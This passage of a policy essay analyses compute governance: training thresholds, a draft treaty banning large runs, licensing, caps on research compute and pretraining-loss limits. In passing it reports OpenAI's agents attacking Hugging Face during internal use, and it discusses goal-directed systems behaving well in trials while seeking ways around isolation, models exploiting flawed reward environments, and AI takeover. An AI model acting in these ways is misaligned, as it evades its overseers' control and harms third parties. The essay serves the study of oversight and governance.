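A ban on training would do little if people could train unnoticed, so the draft would require owners to register any cluster with more speed or memory than 16 H100 chips and keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

If n chips each perform s useful operations per second, a run of C operations takes a time t:

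t = C / (n × s)

At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, the largest unregistered cluster would reach the main limit in:

t = 10^24 / (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 5 years

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chip's top speed. That is about two and a half times as fast, so their estimate is two years.

| Size of run | What the draft requires above this size | Time on 16 H100s at Meta's speed | Time at the faster speed |
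|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | No further training of a finished model | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | No training at all | 5 years | 2 years |

The limit on clusters protects the main ban fairly well, since few developers would wait years for a model that might be outdated when finished. It is much less effective at protecting the ban on further training, which someone could break in a few months with hardware exempt from registration.

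Large data centres can train models too quickly for occasional inspections to be of use. At Meta's speed per chip, 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. The draft calls for continuous on-site monitoring, and owners would have to switch off chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

The threshold of 16 is also a compromise with what inspectors can find. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to locate and that those below 100 may be quite difficult. Their timetable reflects this, with one article giving states 120 days to bring every covered cluster into a declared facility and an appendix allowing about two years for the smallest. In a simulation for *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) found that training spread over many small sites could exceed the proposed limits.

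### The same measure used to license developers

Belfield proposes a starting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A developer planning a larger training run would first have to assess its risks, and regulators might eventually have to approve the run in advance, as they do for rocket launches. Independent testers would examine the model during and after training, and regulators could then decide whether to allow its release. If a developer refused to cooperate, governments could stop it from accumulating advanced chips.

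Two international institutions would support these national rules. The first would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (the IAEA of the title), which inspects nuclear sites and also promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Its AI counterpart would set standards and check compliance, but also promote frontier AI and help participating states with skills and computing infrastructure. The second, similar to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would allow only states that met the agency's standards to import large quantities of the most advanced chips.

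Scher and colleagues would also reserve AI chips for members, but members could use them only to run existing models and carry out small or specially approved training runs. Belfield wants the United States, its allies and leading companies to train frontier models together, and thinks a run of 10^29 FLOP may be possible by 2030. That is 100,000 times the limit in the draft treaty.

Belfield assumes that progress will continue to require more and more compute, and accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if it did not. Kaplan's disclosure about Claude is a problem for the plan, because a licensing requirement that began at 10^26 FLOP would miss some frontier models.

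The licence could in principle become a ban. Belfield writes that a run should not go ahead unless regulators can be assured that its risks are low enough, and a strict regulator might never be satisfied. Scher and colleagues think no regulator could honestly be satisfied today, because nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. The two plans therefore differ on whether any developer could currently produce the evidence that a licence requires.

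They also treat China differently. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, given the rivalry between the United States and China, China's objections to export controls and American fears of espionage. Scher and colleagues would put the two countries jointly in charge. Leaving China out makes some sense if the main danger is a hostile government using AI, but very little if any laboratory might lose control of a system that threatens everyone. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that a Chinese company would catch up after only about six months of an American pause. Raschka's comparison of public models in December 2026 suggests about three months.

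### Harm before release

If an AI system can do harm only through its users, checks before release are well suited to the risk, because a developer can train the system in a guarded building, test it and then decide who may have access.

They also require good security. Belfield reports that no AI company met the third of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Someone who fears only misuse might therefore want to postpone a training run until the developer could protect the resulting model. But that delay would have a clear end, because a developer can buy guards, locks and better software.

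A check at release comes too late if a model does harm during training or internal use, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Better protection against theft would not have stopped the attack.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives two further reasons to act before training. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to watch even the small clusters that can run it. They also cannot prove that a developer has deleted it. The weights of the largest open models fill only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines, so a state could destroy every copy and still fail to convince its rivals.

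Both reasons also apply to misuse, because a surviving copy would be just as useful to a terrorist. If the model is misaligned, it may be unsafe even in the hands of a careful owner who never loses a copy.

### Whether the case for stopping early depends on goals

Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe, could substantially help to build another model that could, or could do either after modification. This definition does not require the model to have goals. A highly capable system could also do great damage before release by being unreliable. For example, if a developer tells an agent to free some computing capacity, the agent might misread the instruction and shut down a hospital's servers. It would need the ability and the access to do this, but no aim of its own. Unreliable behaviour is therefore enough to justify precautions during training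 and internal use.

The risk of errors in AI systems without goals is a weaker reason for a ban that might last decades than the risk from goal-directed systems. Errors with no goal behind them don't become harder to find because people are looking for them. Developers can isolate the system, keep backups, start with small trials and correct each fault as it appears. A goal-directed system might behave well in trials and look for ways around the isolation, so learning from failures could stop working just when a failure would do the most harm. The difference is smaller if thousands of copies share a flaw, because they could all fail at once. Even so, it is easier to imagine people recovering from a widespread fault than from the actions of a capable system working against them.

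Scher and colleagues reason similarly. They expect humanity would probably survive misuse, war and economic upheaval caused by AI, and they see permanent loss of control as the graver danger. They want a halt primarily because of "concerns about misalignment and AI takeover", although they hope people with other worries will support it too. An official could enforce the treaty without a view on whether AI systems have goals, but a government's view on that question would strongly affect whether it thought the treaty worth signing.

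### What a ban would cost

Scher and colleagues admit that the world would lose beneficial uses of AI. They argue that people could keep existing models and develop specialised ones, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable.

The first reply was stronger in 2025. The proposal by Scher and colleagues allowed people to run existing models because those of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. A treaty signed now would have to either permit models like the ones that attacked Hugging Face or police how people use them, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than policing training.

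The second reply depends on the 10 per cent figure, for which Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. In that survey, 38 per cent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most gave a lower figure. Someone who expects AI to remain a tool would probably give an even lower one, and would have little reason to give up decades of progress. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. They want a treaty that can last much longer because nobody knows how hard alignment will be, and leaders could still end it early.

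The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, because developers could otherwise get around a fixed limit on computing by finding better algorithms. With this restriction, the policy loses much of its appeal, which was that chips are easier to control than ideas. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think it feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and inspectors could interview them.

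#### Unwilling states

Some governments might refuse to join, or might join and cheat. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says a ban would need monitoring and enforcement, and cites treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as precedents. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says members would have to help with, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to enforce the ban on outsiders, but would not have to enforce it on them themselves. Those measures begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, the draft authorises sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A state could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters.

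The precedents are mixed. Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but also North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The treaty would be hardest to enforce against the United States and China, the two states in charge. Inspecting a suspected secret site needs the consent of both, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence and, ultimately, the threat of force. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, but it is hard to believe that a nuclear power would keep that promise after losing a data centre. The treaty could probably restrain smaller states if the United States and China both wanted it to, but it could not force either of them to keep supporting it.

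#### Concentration of power

The draft would let officials track researchers, inspect private computers and decide which models anyone may train. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse. They say that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards.

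The comparison is fair within limits, and it gives people who mainly fear misuse a reason to support the ban. It is less persuasive to anyone who doubts that superintelligence is near, because the new powers would take effect immediately. Two governments could also veto the rules for everyone else.

Belfield's plan concentrates power in different hands. Belfield expects critics to say that it unfairly divides states into those allowed to have advanced chips and those that are not, a complaint similar to one made about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belfield replies that American export controls already divide the world this way, and that the plan would at least give excluded states a way to qualify.

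### How governments could lose the option

Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, asks whether governments could still impose such limits if they waited. The compute needed for a given ability falls by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year, so the limit on clusters would lose its effect, as a fixed limit on training does. To give the same protection, a limit that starts at 16 chips would have to fall to one chip within about two and a half years at the slowest estimated rate, or eight months at the fastest. If progress continued until one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett thinks governance through compute would probably become infeasible. Governments would have to inspect ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it would work.

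Barnett also judges how easily governments could undo each change that would make restraint harder.

| Development | Barnett's judgement |
|---|---|
| States refuse international inspections | Reversible |
| Owners find ways to defeat the monitoring of chips | Reversible |
| Chips spread too widely to track | Difficult to reverse |
| Algorithms keep getting more efficient | Almost impossible to reverse |
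| A developer trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible to reverse |

More efficient training methods are a more lasting threat to the ban than a failed negotiation. A government that has refused inspections can later agree to them, but a better training method remains known once researchers have discovered it.

Barnett recommends measures that would keep a ban possible while imposing a fairly small burden. Governments would locate existing chips, keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and require developers to report what their models can do. The United States and China would start sharing information. These measures would not halt AI development, and Belfield's licensing system would need many of them too, so supporters of either plan could back them.

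But these measures don't slow the growth of efficiency. A note in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* advises governments against just keeping the option of a ban open. It argues that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. Barnett agrees that there may be no visible point of no return. That uncertainty is a good argument for precautions with few drawbacks, but it cannot by itself justify a ban with serious ones, because the same argument would apply equally well in any year. The case for acting now has to rest on how dangerous the next models are likely to be.

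## Limits on the compute spent on AI research

A limit on single training runs, even one as low as the draft treaty's, does not cover most of the compute used to improve AI models. Before the final training run for a new model, researchers try out ideas on smaller models, generate training data and test the results. Epoch AI found that final training runs use a small fraction of companies' research and development compute. For the Chinese company MiniMax, the share was about 12 per cent in 2025, excluding its video models. A developer could therefore keep every run below a threshold and still improve its models quickly.

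The draft treaty deals with this by restricting research itself. A milder idea, which gained support in 2026, is to limit the share of a company's chips used to make models more capable.

### Why research became the target

Limits on research compute are mainly a response to recursive self-improvement. Suppose a developer needs 12 months to build a new generation of models, and each generation halves the time needed for the next. The intervals of 12, 6, 3 months and so on add up to less than 24 months however many generations follow, and people have less time to check each generation. In practice, something would run short first. Compute is a likely candidate, because an AI system can propose experiments very quickly but still needs chips to run them. A limit on research compute would bring on that shortage sooner.

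Recursive self-improvement would be risky even if the systems had no goals, because developers would depend on models that nobody had had time to understand. It would be much more dangerous if a system with unintended goals were designing its successor. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" and gives uncertainty about alignment as the reason.

### What Anthropic and METR measured

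On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Five days later Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. According to ratings by Anthropic's own models, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Because the models were rating work by similar models, the ratings are weak evidence of the exact level, but they are better evidence of a rise if the method stayed the same.

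Safety work used about 6 per cent of Anthropic's AI research compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, less than a third of it to serve customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" and therefore a possible means of slowing AI development. Sastry and colleagues made the same argument for controlling chips two years earlier.

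METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was already assessing Anthropic when Amodei made his appeal. From mid-August to late October, it interviewed staff and analysed internal data from the company. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Outsiders cannot check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

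In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR used figures in the private version to calculate a factor of 1.97 on one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

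METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips as well, and that the extra chips deserve part of the credit. Tadepalli uses this model:

progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour, human or artificial, and C is the compute available for research. If both double, progress doubles, with labour contributing a factor of about 1.46 and compute about 1.37. By this accounting, AI's share of the acceleration is less than half. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on this particular equation. If research depends this much on compute, limiting research compute should slow it.

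### Dean and Larsen's proposal

In November 2026 Dean and Larsen, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), worked out how such a limit might operate. The first part of their plan is disclosure:

1. A company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip, and the person or account responsible. Research jobs also carry links to the code, the data, and any AI agents or further jobs that they started, so that an auditor can follow work that agents pass to one another.
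2. The company converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and sorts the jobs using both AI and human reviewers. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms, preparing data, training, and running models internally to help with any of these. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle.
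3. Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the shares, its methods and the likely errors. It also describes about 30 projects that it classed as not adding capability, picked at random in proportion to their compute.
4. An independent auditor verifies the report.

The second part is to move compute away from capabilities work. Dean and Larsen give an example:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
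|---|---|---|
| Making models more capable | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that adds little or no capability, such as safety work | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 66 per cent includes 2 percentage points of customer use that feeds back into training. The starting figures are illustrative, but they put safety and similar work at about 6 per cent of research compute, the same as Anthropic's estimate for safety. After the change, that share would be about 37 per cent.

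The effect of a limit depends on how it defines capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They would exempt safety work, so that companies can spend more on it, and outside access to models, because it spreads power and information. In doubtful cases they prefer to count harmless work as capabilities research, since wrongly exempting capabilities research would let companies evade the limit.

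The random sample of projects offers some protection against false labels. If a tenth of the supposedly harmless research compute went into capabilities, the chance that none of 30 sampled projects came from that tenth would be 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. But a reader would still have to recognise a disguised project from the company's own description.

Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method could not verify a slowdown if companies were determined to get around it, for example by using chips outside the audited total. They think further auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent even in that case. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company reporting a research share of 20 per cent might be using 26 per cent. They suggest first reporting the figures in the safety frameworks that large developers already publish under California's SB 53, then moving them as soon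 as possible to financial disclosures or another channel with real legal liability.

### How much time a cap would buy

Tadepalli's model gives a rough idea of the effect. If research labour stays the same and its compute falls from 66 to 20 per cent of the total, progress slows to:

(20 / 66)^0.45 ≈ 0.58

If the cap cut compute to about 30 per cent of its previous level and labour stayed the same, research would progress at 58 per cent of its previous speed. But AI agents that do research also run on the capped compute, so labour would fall too. If agents did all the research, progress would fall in proportion to compute, to about 30 per cent. The cap would therefore have more effect the more research AI did, which is useful in a measure against recursive self-improvement.

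A share also grows with the total. You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If the fourfold yearly growth continued, 20 per cent of next year's budget would equal 80 per cent of this year's, more than research received before the cap. Research spending would return to its old level after:

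ln(66 / 20) / ln 4 ≈ 0.86 years

That is about ten months, and a cap of 15 per cent would last about thirteen. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would add roughly a year before an "intelligence explosion", the runaway stage of recursive self-improvement. The two estimates agree partly by luck, since the calculation here uses only budgets. Dean and Larsen say that a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to set up a more durable arrangement, such as MIRI's proposed treaty.

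A fixed limit on all the compute a company uses for R&D would not loosen as budgets grow. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends such a cap rather than six-month pauses in training or a moratorium on data centres. But the cap would affect the largest companies first, and they would have a strong incentive to move research to partners.

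There is also evidence that good ideas need less compute than is assumed in these plans. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 pre-training improvements in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concluded that caps on compute alone were unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. This is a serious problem for a rule that limits each experiment separately. A cap on a company's total research compute would also affect small experiments, since they use the same chips, but researchers would respond by choosing their experiments more carefully. Barnett also found that the compute requirements of the more compute-intensive innovations were doubling every year, so a cap is more likely to matter in future.

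### Pretraining loss as an alternative limit

Five days after Dean and Larsen published their plan, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring the models instead. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to track pretraining loss, which shows how well a raw model predicts text before any further training. If the model gives probability p_i to the token that actually comes next at position i, its loss over n tokens is:

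loss = −(1/n) × (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_n)

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models, measured on text from the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, estimates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. Crossing that range would take about eleven months at the old rate and less than seven weeks at the new one.

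Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The condition for crossing a limit therefore concerns what the system itself might do. Someone worried only about malicious customers would have chosen a different condition, such as better safeguards against dangerous requests.

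A limit on loss still applies at the same quality of prediction when researchers find a more efficient way to train, whereas a limit on FLOP would then allow a more capable model. However, nobody can measure a model's loss from outside a data centre. Officials would need access to the raw model and a secret test text, and the four properties that make chips easy to govern would help them very little.

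The figures are also hard to compare. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 140, a loss of 1.0 per token for the first corresponds to 0.71 for the second. Developers could correct for this by measuring loss per character on a shared text.

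Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections, which 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) sets out. His main objection is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. OpenAI's own data support him, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit on loss alone would therefore have captured hardly any of the progress between them.

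Kaplan also argues that a developer could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. He adds that companies unable to improve pre-training would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this kind of training, and says that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A model rewarded for passing a badly designed test can learn to exploit the flaw. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

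These objections are strong against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had already asked for "other measurements". A cap on research compute avoids Kaplan's main objection because reinforcement learning uses chips and so counts towards the total. Developers would still be tempted to favour whichever kind of training yields the most capability per chip, which may be the riskier kind.

### California's proposal and the federal approach

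None of these limits was law in early December 2026. The power to cap recursive self-improvement comes closest to such a limit among the measures that the Governor of California announced in November. The state would also be able to see how far developers had automated their research. Companies would need procedures verified in advance to make the proposed emergency shutdowns possible.

The announcement proposes the authority to set a cap but does not specify how officials would measure it. It describes recursive self-improvement as an AI model designing its own successor "without human input". Read literally, that definition would cover very little in 2026, because people still supervised the research that Claude led. A cap based on it might take effect only after the process had become difficult to stop. Officials could act earlier by limiting the share of compute that goes into capabilities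 research, and two recent California laws could help provide auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

An emergency shutdown has wider appeal than a cap. Officials could use it against a model that had escaped its developer or one that criminals were using for an attack, without first deciding which danger was more likely. A shutdown would work only on copies that the developer controlled.

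Chan and Huamani note that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the proposal on loss as a contribution to the White House Accords, under which AI laboratories agreed to establish safety standards and best practices. A company that keeps to a voluntary limit risks falling behind one that does not. Verified disclosure would help by letting each company see whether its rivals were slowing down.

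### Who has reason to support a cap

People who fear losing control of AI have the clearest reason to support a cap on research compute. The cap applies inside the company before release, when a misaligned system could already do harm or influence the design of its successor. People who expect AI to remain a tool may still worry about change that is too fast to manage, but they would probably see faster research mainly as a source of better medicines and software.

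The risk of misuse is also some reason for a cap because a delay, as with chip controls, would give society time to strengthen its defences. But the cap would have to cover nearly everyone. If only American companies slowed down, Chinese developers who publish their weights, and who are only months behind, might soon catch up. Criminals would then have models as good as the defenders' models. These Chinese developers might slow down too if they rely heavily on distilling American models, but it would be unwise to count on that.

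A person who mainly feared terrorists and hackers would also have more direct measures. Companies could check their customers, protect their weights better and keep the most dangerous models private without reducing research. Some of that research would help defenders. Work on an AI system that finds software flaws would probably count as capabilities research under Dean and Larsen's definition, even if the purpose was to repair those flaws.

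The reallocation could even increase opportunities for misuse. In Dean and Larsen's example, the compute serving customers grows by a factor of about 2.7, and hackers could use some of it to run agents for longer. Compute for the classifiers that look for misuse grows in the same proportion, so checking would keep pace with use but would not become stricter. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests going further by requiring a minimum share of compute for outside customers. Someone worried about what the company's own systems are doing would find this a convenient way to take chips away from research, but someone worried about misuse by customers would prefer to leave the chips idle.

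The argument changes if the likely abusers are inside the company. Executives or officials with private access to AI far ahead of everyone else's could use it to gain power over rivals, voters or other countries, and restricting public access would increase their advantage. A cap on research combined with wide access would reduce it, which is one reason Westover and Sheffield leave outside use uncapped. This argument for the cap is about misuse, so it does not depend on AI systems having goals and would apply even to a perfectly obedient system. It also requires the cap to bind governments, because an official who could limit every company's research while running an exempt project would gain the advantage the cap was meant to prevent.

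## Where the two concerns agree and where they part across the cases

None of the seven cases requires officials to find out whether an AI system has goals, so in that respect they all fit the indifference argument. But the two concerns do not give equally good reasons for adopting each measure. The last two columns of the table give judgements about whether someone with only one of the concerns would have enough reason to adopt the measure.

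| Case | What officials measure | Line | What crossing it triggers | Misuse alone? | Misalignment alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order (revoked) | Operations used in training | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Reporting | Yes | Yes, but hardly for the biological line |
| EU AI Act | Operations used in training | 10^25 | Notification, testing, security, risk reduction | Yes | Yes |
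| California's SB 53 | Operations used in training, and revenue | 10^26, and $500 million for heavier duties | Publishing safety information, reporting incidents | Yes | Yes |
| US export controls | A chip's rated speed (TPP), destination and owner | TPP of 4,800, or less for dense chips | A licence, which officials may refuse | Yes | Weakly |
| Chip Security Act (bill) | A chip's location | Any advanced chip for export | Location checks, reports of diversion | Yes | Hardly |
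| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Operations used in training, and cluster size | 10^24, and 16 H100s | A ban on the run, and registration of the cluster | Hardly | Yes, if the danger is near |
| Dean and Larsen's cap on research compute | Share of compute spent on making models more capable | 15 to 20 per cent | Moving the excess to other uses | Only if the likely abusers are inside the company | Yes |

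Apart from the biological line, someone with either fear could support the executive order, the EU Act and SB 53, because these laws mostly produce information that both camps can use. Export controls and location checks depend on who holds the chips, which matters much more for misuse, while the draft treaty and the research cap apply before a model has any customers. Both camps can use the same instrument in all seven cases, but they have equally good reason to accept the consequence only in the first three.

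The two concerns might also come to agree more about the need for information. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which also published Dean and Larsen's plan. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that audited reports on how companies use their chips would help enforce nearly every plan for slowing AI, short of switching the chips off. This includes rules that don't mention compute. For example, if a law made companies wait before using a new model in their own research, a company could break it by running the model on unmonitored chips. Lifland wants a slowdown as soon as possible, but the reports would also interest someone who only wanted to know how much compute a company uses to detect misuse.

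### Agreement without a shared reason

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, named arrangements of this kind in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). He described how people in a legal dispute can agree on a result, and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. The California Legislature did much the same in SB 53 when it listed dangerous kinds of behaviour without saying what causes them.

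The philosopher John Rawls had a related idea, the "overlapping consensus". Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online guide, explains it with Catholics and secular humanists who support the same principles of justice, each for reasons from their own tradition. Supporters of compute controls resemble Rawls's citizens in that MIRI and Hendrycks and colleagues have each worked out their reasons at length. But they agree on a policy on chips, which is much more specific than a theory of justice and closer to what Sunstein had in mind.

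Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They wanted to reconcile researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, with those who worry about far more advanced systems. They recommend the kind of agreement Sunstein describes when a dispute is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. They cite as a precedent the scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists kept to a few concrete policy goals, won over officials, and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and may have lost influence over policy as a result.

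The dispute over AI goals seems to meet both conditions, but Stix and Maas warn that these agreements can be brittle, because people who never discuss their reasons do not know where the agreement stops. It may then break down suddenly when the technology changes. Support for the 10^25 threshold could break down this way as training becomes more efficient.

An early agreement can also end a discussion that would have led both sides to something better. SB 53 may be an example, since it defines an incident so narrowly that California law did not clearly require the attack on Hugging Face to be reported.

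Finally, people may agree only on a phrase. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, sees some value in this, because a formula such as "freedom of speech" lets people who disagree write a constitution together. Stix and Maas are more worried about a general principle that hides the disagreement and still gives no guidance on what to do.

"Pacing" may be turning into such a phrase. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. In late November he proposed a legal waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, cites a Reuters report that the proposed wait is 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait itself. Anthropic is also delaying the pre-training of its next model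 by at least six weeks. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician who wants development to stop altogether, writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the 14-day offer left him nearly speechless.

### A small decision model

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate why people who want different strong measures might settle on the same weak one. Suppose a government can choose one of three policies: requiring reports, requiring safeguards when a developer releases a model, or halting the training of more capable models. Let p be the probability that unintended harm can arise before release. The values are net benefits in arbitrary units, and doing nothing counts as zero.

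| Policy | Value if harm comes only through users | Value if harm can arise before release | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Safeguards at release | 7 | −1 | 7(1 − p) − p = 7 − 8p |
| Halting | −10 | 20 | −10(1 − p) + 20p = 30p − 10 |

Safeguards at release prevent most harm by users, but their drawbacks outweigh their benefits if the harm happens before release. A halt would mean losing the benefits of better models, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents a greater loss.

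Reporting beats doing nothing at every value of p, yet it is never the best choice. Safeguards are best when p is low, and halting overtakes them when:

30p − 10 > 7 − 8p

p > 17/38 ≈ 0.45

At that point both are worth about 3.4, which is still more than reporting.

An official who puts p at 0.1 values safeguards at 6.2 and halting at −7, while one who puts p at 0.9 values safeguards at −0.2 and halting at 17. Each considers the other's preferred policy worse than doing nothing, so reporting is the only policy both would accept. This may partly explain why the first compute laws require so much information but prohibit little. It also means wide support for a reporting rule is poor evidence that anyone thinks reporting is enough.

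The model undervalues reporting in one respect, because it treats the choice as final. Suppose reports revealed for certain whether harm could arise before release. The government could then pick the better policy each time, with an expected value of:

7(1 − p) + 20p = 7 + 13p

At p = 0.45 that is about 12.9, compared with 3.5 for the best choice without the information. Real reports would reveal much less and might come too late. Still, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) defends safety advocates' record in these terms. He writes that they had concentrated on transparency laws, export controls and similar measures because these kept options open or gave warning of what was coming, but he adds that such measures "are not enough".

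Governments can also combine policies, and the value of each policy depends on what others do. If rival states ignored a halt, its value might fall from 20 to 5 in the case where harm can arise before release. Halting would then be worth more than safeguards only if p were above about 0.74. An official who put p at 0.6 would support a halt on the original figures but oppose it on these, even with the same view of AI systems.

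Better inspection tools would have the opposite effect. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) points out that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because nobody can yet check reliably what the chips are computing. With working tools, the data centres could go back to other work. If this reduced the loss from a halt by 6 units whichever way harm arises, halting would overtake safeguards at p ≈ 0.29.

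The model also ignores misuse before release, for instance by thieves or by a company's own executives. And p is not the probability that AI systems have goals. A system without goals could do harm during testing through a simple error, while a careful developer might contain a system that had them. Let g be the probability that a system has goals nobody intended. Let a be the chance that such a system can do harm before release, and b the same chance for a system without such goals. Then:

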